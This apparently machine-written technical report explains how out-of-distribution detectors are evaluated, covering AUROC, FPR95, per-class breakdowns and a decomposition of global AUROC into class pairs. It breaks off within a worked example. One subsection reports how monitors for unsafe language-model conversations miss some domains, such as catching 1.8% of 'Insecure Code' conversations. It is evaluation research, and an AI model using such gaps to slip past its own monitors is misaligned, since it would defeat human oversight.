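# Class-conditional evaluation of out-of-distribution detectors

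## What does an OOD detector do, and what does its AUROC measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and the OOD inputs in this literature mostly belong to none of those classes. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, may well be given a picture of a house number, a bottle or a patch of woven cloth once it is in use. If a detector flags such an input, the wider system can fall back on a cautious default or pass the case to a person.

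*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for such detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the ID distribution has essentially none. A photograph of a car is therefore OOD for a classifier of animals, but a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID, because "dog" is the correct label even if the blur makes the dog hard to recognize.

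### From logits to a forced choice

The last layer of a classifier gives each class c a real number, its logit z_c. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest p_c. It has no "none of these" option, so it assigns a known class even to an input that belongs to none of them, and it can do so with high apparent confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the predicted digit had an average softmax probability of 91%.

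Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and horse gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4, 1 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If a photograph of a house number then gets the logits 2, −1 and −2, every logit is lower by two, which suggests weaker evidence for all three classes. But the probabilities are exactly the same, and the prediction is again "cat".

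An OOD detector adds an OOD score S(x) to the classifier's output. It flags the input x as OOD if S(x) is at or above a threshold λ and accepts it as ID otherwise. Five scores recur in studies of per-class detection. In this report, a higher score always means "more likely OOD", although several of the original papers define the scores as measures of confidence, with the opposite sign. The input's feature vector h contains the activations of the layer just before the logits.

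- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): S = −max_c p_c, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed.
- Maximum logit: S = −max_c z_c, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.
- Energy: S = −log Σ_c exp(z_c), from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*.
- Mahalanobis distance: S = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c), where μ_c is the mean training feature of class c and C is one covariance matrix shared by all classes, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.
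- Nearest-neighbour distance: S = ‖h′ − h′_(k)‖, where h′ is the feature vector scaled to length one and h′_(k) is its k-th nearest neighbour among the scaled training features, from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*.

The cat and the house number show how the scores that use only the classifier's output differ. MSP is −0.94 for both inputs, so it doesn't distinguish them. The maximum-logit score is −4 for the cat and −2 for the house number, and the energy is −4.07 and −2.07, so both scores rank the house number as more unusual. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. For ID inputs, the energy tends to be low and the maximum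 logit high, so the two partly cancel in the sum.

MSP can also fail in the other direction. If a photograph of an animal halfway between cat and dog gets the logits 4, 4 and 0, its top probability drops to about 0.50, so MSP rates it as more likely to be out-of-distribution, even though the maximum logit is still 4. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that this happens often when a classifier has hundreds of similar classes, and their results are consistent with this. The two scores performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10, but on Places365, a large set of scene photographs, using the maximum logit instead of MSP raised the average AUROC (explained below) from 76.0% to 85.8%.

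The two distance scores use features to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Lee and colleagues model each class as a Gaussian with its own centre and a shape shared by all classes, then measure the distance to the closest Gaussian. Their full method also perturbs the input slightly and combines several layers of the network, so results labelled "Mahalanobis" do not always come from the plain formula. Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption after finding that their network's features failed a statistical test for it. Their score uses an input's neighbours in the training data but does not use the neighbours' class labels.

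### The ROC curve and the area under it

The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags as OOD, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts as ID. Lowering the threshold λ catches more OOD inputs but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of OOD inputs caught (one minus the miss rate) against the false alarm rate as λ falls from above the highest score to the lowest. The AUROC is the area under that curve.

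For example, three ID inputs might have the scores 1, 3 and 4, and three OOD inputs the scores 2, 5 and 6. With λ above 6, the detector flags nothing, and the curve starts at the bottom left corner. Lowering λ to 5 catches two of the three OOD inputs without a false alarm, so the curve rises vertically to 2/3. Lowering it to 3 adds two false alarms but catches no more OOD inputs, so the curve moves horizontally to a false alarm rate of 2/3. At λ = 2 the detector catches the last OOD input and the curve rises to 1, and at λ = 1 the detector flags everything and the curve ends at the top right corner. The area under the curve consists of a rectangle 2/3 wide and 2/3 high and another 1/3 wide and 1 high, so the AUROC is 4/9 + 3/9 = 7/9, or about 0.78.

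Counting pairs gives the same number. Three ID and three OOD inputs form nine pairs. The OOD inputs with scores 5 and 6 each score higher than all three ID inputs, and the one with score 2 scores higher than only the ID input with score 1, so the OOD input scores higher in seven of the nine pairs. In general, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting one half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every OOD input above every ID input has an AUROC of 1. Many papers report the AUROC as a percentage.

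AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so −p and −log p give the same AUROC, as does any other rescaling that keeps the order. It compares every ID input with every OOD input, regardless of the classes the classifier assigned them, which is why pooling all classes can mislead. With 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD test images, a common size, a single AUROC summarises 100 million comparisons.

A detector's AUROC also depends on which in-distribution and OOD datasets are used to measure it. Sun and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on one CIFAR-10 classifier with five OOD datasets. Its AUROC was 98.63% on iSUN, a set of shrunken scene photographs, and 69.56% on Places365, which also consists of scenes. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort their test sets into "near" and "far" OOD. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures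 and scenes.

### How the AUROC became the standard measure

The practice goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, which proposed test tasks and measures along with the MSP baseline. They rejected plain accuracy because it can be high for a detector that always guesses whichever is more common, in-distribution or OOD. With the AUROC, they also didn't have to fix a threshold, which would have meant deciding how many false alarms to accept for each OOD input caught. In their first tables, MSP reached an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes and 85% for handwritten digits against letters in printed typefaces. It reached only 61% when a grammar tagger for newspaper text was tested on weblogs, which they marked as unusually close to the training data. The random noise, despite its average confidence of 91%, gave an AUROC of 90% because the real digits tended to get even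 higher confidence.

Later work kept using AUROC. It is the main metric in *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, and in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, the great majority of detection tasks on images use AUROC, together with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) and FPR95.

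AUPR accounts for the rarity of OOD inputs, which AUROC does not. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. Suppose one pixel in a hundred shows an unfamiliar object, and a detector catches 95% of those pixels with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 pixels, it flags 95 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about five flags in six are false. The AUROC would be the same if OOD and in-distribution pixels were equally common. In simulated street scenes, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.3% for the maximum logit but an AUPR of 10.6%. Because OOD pixels are rare, *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), which tests the detection of foreign objects in road scenes, ranks methods by average precision and treats ROC-based measures as unsuitable.

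Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Most papers justify OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, but the AUROC measures how well a detector separates ID from OOD images. Flagging a misclassified ID image therefore lowers a detector's AUROC, even though a user would want the warning.

### FPR95 and its two meanings

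Anyone who deploys a detector has to pick a threshold, and FPR95 describes performance at one threshold. It is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. What it measures depends on whether in-distribution or OOD inputs count as "positive", and researchers do not agree on that. The choice doesn't affect the AUROC because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, swapping the two sides and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

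Most work on image classification treats ID inputs as positive. A true positive is an accepted ID input and a false positive is an accepted OOD input, so FPR95 is the miss rate, the share of OOD inputs accepted, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) used this definition in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* when they reported a fall from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with their own method, ODIN. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also use it. Lee and colleagues report the complement, the share of OOD inputs caught at the same threshold, so their improvement from 45.6% to 90.9% on one pair of datasets is a drop in the miss rate from 54.4% to 9.1%. The convention suits the way developers set thresholds, because they have plenty of ID data but can rarely know what OOD inputs they will encounter.

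In anomaly segmentation, the task of marking unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel in an otherwise normal scene, anomalies are the positive class. FPR95 is then the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this choice on safety grounds, saying that the application requires 95% detection and that FPR95 measures the false alarms that result.

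The two figures describe different points on the ROC curve, so no formula converts one into the other. We can see this in the six toy scores by using 100% instead of 95%. A threshold that accepts every ID input misses one in three OOD inputs, while a threshold that catches every OOD input wrongly flags two in three ID inputs.

AUROC and FPR95, the share of OOD inputs a detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, can rank detectors differently. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the energy and Mahalanobis scores had almost the same average FPR95, 38.02% and 37.94%, but their average AUROCs were 93.05% and 86.50%.

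The field of application is only a rough guide to which FPR95 a paper reports. *OpenOOD* (2022) and its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5*, both deal with image classification, but the first counts ID images as positive and the second counts OOD images as positive. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent for their choice, but Hendrycks and Gimpel treated ID images as positive in their vision experiments and reported the AUPR both ways. The 2024 survey defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs taken for ID, then describes it as a tendency to "false alarms", a term that usually means the opposite error. *OpenMIBOOD* declares OOD inputs positive but takes its FPR95 at the point where the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly. Under that definition the rate would be 5% for every detector, so the figure makes sense only as a miss rate.

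## What is a class-conditional evaluation, and which breakdowns do studies report?

A class-conditional evaluation groups the test inputs by the class that the classifier predicts and measures the detector separately within each group. For an animal classifier, one group contains every input the classifier labels "cat". Most of these are photographs of cats, a few are dogs misclassified as cats, and the rest are OOD inputs, such as house numbers, which are included because the classifier must assign every input to one of its classes. A detector works well in this group if it gives the house numbers higher scores than the animals.

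### Measures for one predicted class

Let ŷ(x) be the class that the classifier predicts for the input x. The within-class AUROC of class k is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input when the classifier has assigned both to k, with ties again counting one half:

AUROC_k = P(S(x_OOD) > S(x_ID) | ŷ(x_OOD) = ŷ(x_ID) = k) + ½ P(S(x_OOD) = S(x_ID) | ŷ(x_OOD) = ŷ(x_ID) = k)

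If the group contains n_k ID inputs and m_k OOD inputs, the evaluator compares n_k × m_k pairs. The within-class AUROC has the same scale as the global AUROC, but it excludes pairs whose inputs have different predicted classes.

With a global threshold λ, the false alarm rate of class k is the share of the group's ID inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate of class k is the share of the group's OOD inputs that it accepts:

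FA_k(λ) = P(S(x) ≥ λ | x is ID and ŷ(x) = k)

M_k(λ) = P(S(x) < λ | x is OOD and ŷ(x) = k)

With class-wise thresholds, each class k has its own cut-off λ_k instead of a shared λ. Developers usually choose each λ_k on held-out ID data so that every class has the same false alarm rate, for example 5%. At a 5% false alarm rate, the miss rate for a class is its FPR95, as the term is commonly used in image classification.

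To see how the measures differ, suppose a test set has eight ID and eight OOD inputs, and the classifier labels six of them "cat" and the other ten "dog".

| | Predicted "cat" | Predicted "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of ID inputs | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Scores of OOD inputs | 4, 6 | 3, 5, 7, 7, 9, 11 |
| Within-class AUROC | 7/8 = 0.875 | 12/24 = 0.50 |
| Global threshold of 8: false alarms | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
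| Global threshold of 8: misses | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Class-wise thresholds of 4 and 9: false alarms | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Class-wise thresholds of 4 and 9: misses | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 |

The global threshold flags a quarter of all ID inputs, and both false alarms are in the "dog" group. It flags nothing in the "cat" group, so the detector misses both OOD inputs there. With class-wise thresholds, the false alarm rate is 25% in each group, and the detector catches both OOD inputs labelled "cat" but still misses four of the six labelled "dog". The AUROCs stay the same because moving a threshold does not change the order of the scores.

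A high miss rate at the global threshold can therefore have two causes. In the "cat" group, the scores separate ID from OOD inputs fairly well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. In the "dog" group, the scores carry no information about which inputs are OOD, so no cut-off will help. The rates at the global threshold describe what users will experience when a system with a single cut-off answers "cat" or "dog". The within-class AUROC measures whether the score could support a better cut-off, and the rates at class-wise thresholds show how much a particular choice of cut-offs helps.

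### Why group inputs by predicted class?

Most OOD inputs have no true class that an evaluator could use to group them with ID inputs. The predicted class is the only class label that every input has, and it is known at run time. When a classifier predicts "sea lion", the operator cannot tell whether the picture shows a sea lion, but can look up how reliable the detector is on inputs with that prediction. If the detector is unreliable on them, the operator can change the threshold for that class or send all such inputs to a person.

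The predicted class also determines what the system does next. Suppose a car's classifier identifies traffic signs, and the detector accepts an advertising board. The car brakes for no reason if the classifier labels the board a stop sign, but may accelerate if it labels the board an end-of-speed-limit sign. A global miss rate counts both misses equally.

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) build their method on this grouping in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They divide the space of possible logit vectors into one region per class, where that class has the largest logit, and give each region its own threshold. They observe that most earlier detectors treat all the data as a whole, regardless of which class an input activates.

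Grouping OOD inputs by predicted class makes classifiers harder to compare. Two networks trained on the same images may classify the same picture of a house number differently, one as "cat" and the other as "horse", so their "cat" groups contain different OOD inputs. If one network has a higher within-class AUROC, that may only be because its group contains easier inputs. Within-class AUROC depends on the classifier and the OOD test set as well as the detector.

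### Summaries over classes

An evaluator can list the results for each of ten classes but has to summarize the results for a thousand. Four summaries are useful, and each addresses a different concern.

- The unweighted mean, (1/K) Σ_k AUROC_k for K classes, treats every class alike. It describes performance in an average class, including classes that attract few OOD inputs in the test set. In the example above it is 0.69.
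- The mean weighted by OOD inputs, Σ_k m_k AUROC_k / Σ_k m_k, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input with the same predicted class. It suits a developer who expects OOD inputs in use to spread over the classes as they do in the test set. In the example it is only 0.59, because most OOD inputs land in the weak "dog" group.
- The worst class, here 0.50, matters where failure in a single class is enough to cause harm. With few samples per class, the lowest value is partly bad luck.
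- The spread, as a range or standard deviation, shows how far a single class may lie from the mean. The range in the example is 0.375.

The same summaries work for false alarm and miss rates, although a mean of false alarm rates should weight each class by its number of ID inputs. A class that receives no OOD inputs has no within-class AUROC. This can easily happen when the OOD inputs are all similar, such as a set made up only of digits, so a summary should include the number of classes it covers.

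### Breakdowns of the ID inputs

Researchers already break down detection results in several other ways. They group either the ID or the OOD inputs by a property that the predicted class does not capture. These breakdowns can reveal large differences that do not appear in a global figure, but they do not measure how detection varies by predicted class.

Evaluators can group ID inputs by their true class. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) describes a strict version called one-class detection, in which the evaluator treats one class of a dataset as ID and all the others as OOD, then repeats this for every class. *MOODv2* (2024) contains the full results for CIFAR-10. With the Mahalanobis distance and a pretrained vision transformer (a common type of image network), the AUROC averaged over the nine OOD classes ranged from 89.12% when cats were the ID class to 97.82% when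 trucks were.

Individual pairs varied far more. With airplanes as the ID class and ships as OOD, the AUROC was 65.74%, the lowest of the 90 pairs. With the roles reversed, it was 90.26%. Similarly, the AUROC was 68.55% with cats as ID and dogs as OOD, but 88.92% with the roles reversed. Visual resemblance between two classes is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain these results.

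These numbers come close to a per-class evaluation, but a one-class detector does not predict a class. It never chooses between "cat" and "dog", so the OOD set contains every image of the other classes, including trucks that no reasonable classifier would label "cat". An evaluator can also group the inputs of an ordinary ten-class classifier by true class to see which ID inputs most resemble OOD inputs. But the OOD inputs would still form one pool, and the operator would not know the true class at run time.

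Another option is to split ID inputs by whether the classifier labelled them correctly. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of the image network ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. They compared OOD images separately with correctly classified and misclassified ID images. They give detailed figures for three detectors, including KNN, which uses nearest-neighbour distance, and GRAM, which uses statistics from the network's intermediate layers.

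| Detector | Correct ID vs. OOD | Incorrect ID vs. OOD | Correct vs. incorrect ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

The three detectors perform almost equally on correctly classified images. On misclassified images, MSP falls by 23 percentage points and GRAM does not fall. The difference comes from how well each score separates the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers, which the last column gives as an AUROC computed without OOD images. MSP separates them well because misclassified images tend to have a low top probability. OOD images do too, so MSP has trouble telling misclassified images from OOD images. GRAM's score is unrelated to whether the classifier is right.

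For a given model and OOD set, the overall AUROC is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the shares of correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, because both groups are compared with the same OOD images. Most ID images are classified correctly in all of these models, so the overall AUROC stays near the value in the first column. For KNN, the overall AUROC is 87.93%. A weakness on misclassified images can therefore barely affect the overall AUROC.

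Whether MSP's confusion of errors with OOD inputs is a weakness depends on the detector's purpose. Krumpl and colleagues want a detector to perform well on both groups, since its scores should reflect a change in distribution and not just the classifier's uncertainty. Jaeger and colleagues want detectors to catch a classifier's mistakes as well, and by that standard the confusion does little harm.

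The gap between correctly and incorrectly classified images averaged about ten percentage points across all 21 detectors. According to the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, it nearly vanished for every detector on two of the networks, trained with MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice pairs of training images. Detection was worse overall on these two networks, with average AUROCs of 84.13% and 79.65%, against 89.07% for the network with standard training.

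### Breakdowns of the OOD inputs

The most detailed results group OOD inputs by what they depict. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduces a test set built for this purpose, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). It contains 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes and is meant for classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

They built NINCO because the existing test sets contained many images that were not OOD. In random samples of 400 images from each set, they found objects from the 1,000 training classes in 59.5% of the Places images and 57.0% of the Species images. Some categories overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" with the ImageNet class "hay", and other images happened to have an ImageNet object in the background. For NINCO, they checked every image themselves and removed it if such an object was even partly visible or if they were in doubt.

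This kind of contamination would distort a class-conditional evaluation especially badly, because the errors would fall only on the classes that overlap with the OOD set. If the OOD set includes an image of a hayfield, a good classifier assigns it to "hay" with justified confidence, and the evaluator counts a miss for that class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues set a global threshold that accepts 95% of ID images and report the miss rate for each OOD class. The Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer had the lowest average miss rate, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions. It also accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders, 84% of donuts and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which the classifier often mistook for barn spiders, bagels and burritos, respectively. A similar network trained on a larger set of classes that included "fur seal" identified 92%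 of the fur seals correctly, so the difference between fur seals and sea lions is visible in the images.

They summarize the results with the unweighted mean of the 64 miss rates, but recommend that evaluators always publish the distribution over classes and the individual results as well, because a single aggregate can hide outliers. For example, in their tests with simple synthetic images, a detector called ViM, on the same kind of transformer, caught every plain black image and missed every plain white one. They propose leaving such tests, which any good detector should pass, out of the mean and instead counting how many a detector fails, where a failure is a miss rate above 10%.

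When no separate OOD set exists, researchers can leave out one of the training classes and use it as OOD data. McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hi-OSCAR* for a system that recognizes a person's activity from body-worn motion sensors. They recorded 19 activities, and for each one they trained the system on the other 18 and measured how well it separated the missing activity from the rest. The AUROC was 0.898 when the missing activity was dragging a heavy bag, 0.524 for walking and 0.295 for running. The value for running is well below chance, meaning that in about seven comparisons out of ten, the system rated a familiar activity as more likely to be OOD than running. The unweighted average of the 19 values is 0.66, well below the value for dragging and well above the value for running.

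McCarthy and colleagues point out that the activities with the lowest values all had similar activities among the remaining classes. But similarity alone does not determine the result. OpenNet, another detector they tested with the same feature extractor, scored 0.731 for running and 0.631 for dragging, the opposite order. Some values are also uncertain. For kicking, the mean AUROC was 0.591 with a standard deviation of 0.304 across test runs.

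In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to brain–computer interfaces, which read intended movements from electrical signals on the scalp. They used three datasets of four classes each, such as movements of the left hand, right hand and feet, and trained a separate model for each person. Even the best method on average, which runs the network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off, had a median AUROC of only 0.597 to 0.737, depending on the dataset.

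The choice of missing class made a statistically significant difference in two of the three datasets. In both, rest was easier to detect than a left-hand movement. In the third dataset, which had nine participants, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Within each dataset, results for the left and right hands were similar, which Mulder and colleagues attribute to the two signals being roughly mirror images. They note that rest produces little or no activity. As with the motion sensors, the pattern depended on the detector. In one dataset, hand movements were easier to detect with one method and harder with another.

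Leaving out a class changes the classifier as well as the OOD data. The system trained without the running class has a different set of 18 known activities from the one trained without the dragging class, so their results are not a breakdown of a single global AUROC.

Results by kind of OOD input can suggest which predicted classes have poor detection. Fur seals are often classified as "sea lion", so detection in that class is probably poor. Confirming this would require the scores of the ID images and all other OOD images classified as "sea lion". The 98% miss rate has the same two possible causes as in the example of cats and dogs. Fur seals may score no higher than real sea lions, or both may score low compared with other classes, so that a threshold suited to the whole dataset is too lenient for this class.

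### Breakdown by domain in language-model monitoring

Groups of OOD inputs can also be broader than classes. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* ranks methods for detecting unsafe conversations with language models, including kinds of misconduct absent from the detectors' training data. For each unsafe domain, it lists the share of conversations that a method catches at a threshold that flags 1% of a single pool of safe ID conversations. The leading method in May 2026 combined the Mahalanobis distance with a guard model trained to recognise unsafe conversations. It caught 87.9% of conversations in "Controlling" and 1.8% in "Insecure Code".

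Its overall score was 46.7%. The leaderboard describes this column as the unweighted mean over the OOD domains, but the seven OOD values average 40.3%. The mean reaches 46.7% only if it also includes the method's 91.3% on in-distribution unsafe conversations. Even a simple mean can therefore overstate a detector's OOD performance if it includes an easy group by mistake.

A pooled false alarm rate also offers no guarantee for a group that is missing from the pool, even if the threshold flags only 1% of familiar safe conversations. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms on 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. The rate fell to 7.6% after the researchers added twenty such conversations to the detector's training data. These results show how much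 domains can differ, but they cannot be regrouped by predicted class as an image classifier's can, because the monitors do not sort conversations into topics or tasks.

### What benchmarks report

Standard benchmarks for image classifiers do not include a per-class measure. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues define AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 over whole ID and OOD test sets. One of their two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K is NINCO, which has 64 classes, and a single AUROC for the dataset does not show which of those classes a detector misses. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey of detectors based on models that link images and text, lists AUROC and FPR95 among the widely used metrics.

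Most critics of these metrics have focused on problems other than performance within a class. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) argues that the metrics ignore how the scores are distributed and how clearly the scores separate ID from OOD inputs. It stresses the need for a global detection threshold.

Small samples can explain why per-class results are missing for some datasets, but not for all. The *OpenOOD v1.5* test set for ImageNet-1K has 45,000 ID images, or 45 per class, and NINCO would add fewer than six OOD images per predicted class on average. For CIFAR-10, there are 9,000 ID test images across ten classes, or about 900 per class.

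Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that reports the AUROC within each predicted class on a standard benchmark. The searches did not cover the wider web, so such results may exist elsewhere. The closest published evidence is a set of false alarm rates that Guarrera and colleagues measured for each class, and box plots of the scores in each predicted class of a road scene.

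## How can a global AUROC be high while detection within a class fails?

A global AUROC compares ID inputs with OOD inputs, and when there are many classes, the two inputs in most pairs have different predicted classes. The detector can rank such a pair correctly just because one class typically has higher scores than the other, even if it performs at chance within both classes. A detector can also fail in a class that receives too few OOD inputs to affect the global AUROC. Splitting the AUROC by pairs of classes shows how large these effects can be.

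### Splitting the AUROC by pairs of classes

Let p_k be the share of ID inputs that the classifier assigns to class k, and q_l the share of OOD inputs that it assigns to class l. Let A_kl be the AUROC for separating OOD inputs assigned to class l from ID inputs assigned to class k, so that A_kk is the within-class AUROC of class k.

Now draw one ID input and one OOD input at random. The two draws are independent, so the ID input belongs to class k and the OOD input to class l with probability p_k × q_l. In that case the OOD input scores higher with probability A_kl. Adding up all the cases gives

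Global AUROC = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l A_kl

The equation holds for any distribution of scores. It also holds exactly in a finite test set, where p_k q_l is the fraction of all ID–OOD pairs that fall into that combination of classes. The earlier example with eight ID and eight OOD inputs, labelled "cat" or "dog", has 64 pairs:

| ID input predicted as | OOD input predicted as | Share of pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
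| cat | cat | 8/64 | 0.875 |
| dog | dog | 24/64 | 0.50 |
| cat | dog | 24/64 | 0.917 |
| dog | cat | 8/64 | 0.25 |

The weighted sum is 43/64, or 0.67. The within-class pairs alone give 0.59 and the cross-class pairs alone give 0.75, so the cross-class pairs make the detector look better than it is within the classes.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved this decomposition for a risk score applied to any number of demographic groups. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, derived the same formula for clusters of data and believed theirs to be the first formal version. In their smallest example, which has six cases in two clusters, the overall AUC is 0.889, but the AUC within one of the clusters is only 0.5.

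The within-class comparisons have a total weight of Σ_k p_k q_k. If the classifier assigns equally many ID inputs to each of K classes, every p_k is 1/K. The weight is then (1/K) Σ_k q_k = 1/K, however unevenly the OOD inputs spread over the classes, because the shares q_k add up to one. Within-class comparisons therefore have 10% of the weight in the global AUROC with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand. In a test with 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images, a thousand classes give only 100,000 within-class comparisons out of 100 million. If the OOD images also spread evenly, each class contributes 100 comparisons, or one in a million of the total.

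Within-class comparisons can have much more weight when the classes are unequal in size. If one class receives 90% of the ID inputs and 90% of the OOD inputs, 81% of all comparisons are within that class, and the global AUROC mostly measures detection there.

Only a perfect global value rules out a weak class. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in clinical data, points out for two groups that an overall value of 1 requires every term in the sum to be 1. Suppose ten classes receive equally many ID inputs, and the classifier assigns all OOD inputs to one class whose scores are higher than those of the other nine. The detector could do no better than chance within that class and still rank every OOD input correctly against the ID inputs in the other nine, giving a global AUROC of 0.95. With a thousand classes, the global AUROC would be 0.9995. This is the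 most extreme case, but an OOD set of very similar images could produce a weaker version of the same effect.

### Three examples with two classes

Three examples show different ways the global and within-class AUROCs can diverge. In each, the scores in every group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The difference between two independent scores then has variance 2, so the AUROC for a pair of groups is Φ(d/√2), where d is the OOD mean minus the ID mean and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUROC is 0.5 for d = 0, 0.983 for d = 3, 0.017 for d = −3, and almost exactly 1 for d = 6.

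| | A: rare failure | B: borrowed separation | C: hidden skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ID score in classes 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 |
| Mean OOD score in classes 1 and 2 | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 3 and 6 |
| Share of ID inputs in classes 1 and 2 | any | 90% and 10% | 50% and 50% |
| Share of OOD inputs in classes 1 and 2 | 95% and 5% | 10% and 90% | 50% and 50% |
| Within-class AUROC in classes 1 and 2 | 0.98 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.98 and 0.98 |
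| Mean within-class AUROC, weighted by OOD inputs | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Global AUROC | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

### Example A: failure in a rare class

In example A, the classifier assigns 95% of OOD inputs to class 1, where the detector's AUROC is 0.983. It assigns the other 5% to class 2, where OOD and ID scores have the same distribution, so the AUROC is 0.5. ID scores also have the same distribution in both classes, so the global AUROC is 0.95 × 0.983 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.959, however the ID inputs are divided between the classes.

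A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the ID inputs in each class. At that threshold, the detector misses 8.8% of the OOD inputs in class 1 and 95% of those in class 2. The overall miss rate is only 13%, even though the detector is useless for one of the classifier's two classes. No other threshold would help in class 2, as in the earlier "dog" group.

If the detector worked equally well in both classes, its global AUROC would be 0.983, so the failure lowers it by only 0.024. If class 2 received one OOD input in a thousand instead of one in twenty, the failure would lower the global AUROC only from 0.9831 to 0.9826. The fur seals that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, one of 64 OOD classes, may be a real example of such a rare failure. Detection can also fail in a class because its ID inputs score too high. Suppose the mean score is 3 both for all OOD inputs and for the ID inputs in a class that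 receives 5% of the ID data. The AUROC in that class is then 0.5, while the global AUROC is again 0.959.

### Example B: separation borrowed from the classes

In example B, the detector cannot tell ID from OOD inputs in either class. But all inputs predicted as class 2 score about three points higher than those predicted as class 1, whether they are ID or OOD. Real classes can have such offsets too, for instance because some are harder to recognise than others. Most ID inputs land in the low-scoring class and most OOD inputs in the high-scoring one, so 81% of all comparisons are between an ID input in class 1 and an OOD input in class 2. The detector wins 98.3% of these comparisons. The full sum is

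0.09 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.983 + 0.01 × 0.017 = 0.886

At a threshold of 1.5, the detector flags 7% of inputs in class 1 and 93% in class 2, and within each class the rate is the same for ID and OOD inputs. Pooled over both classes, however, it flags 85% of OOD inputs and only 15% of ID inputs. Even if we replaced the score with a constant for each class, such as 0 for class 1 and 1 for class 2, the global AUROC would be 0.90, although the score would depend only on the predicted class.

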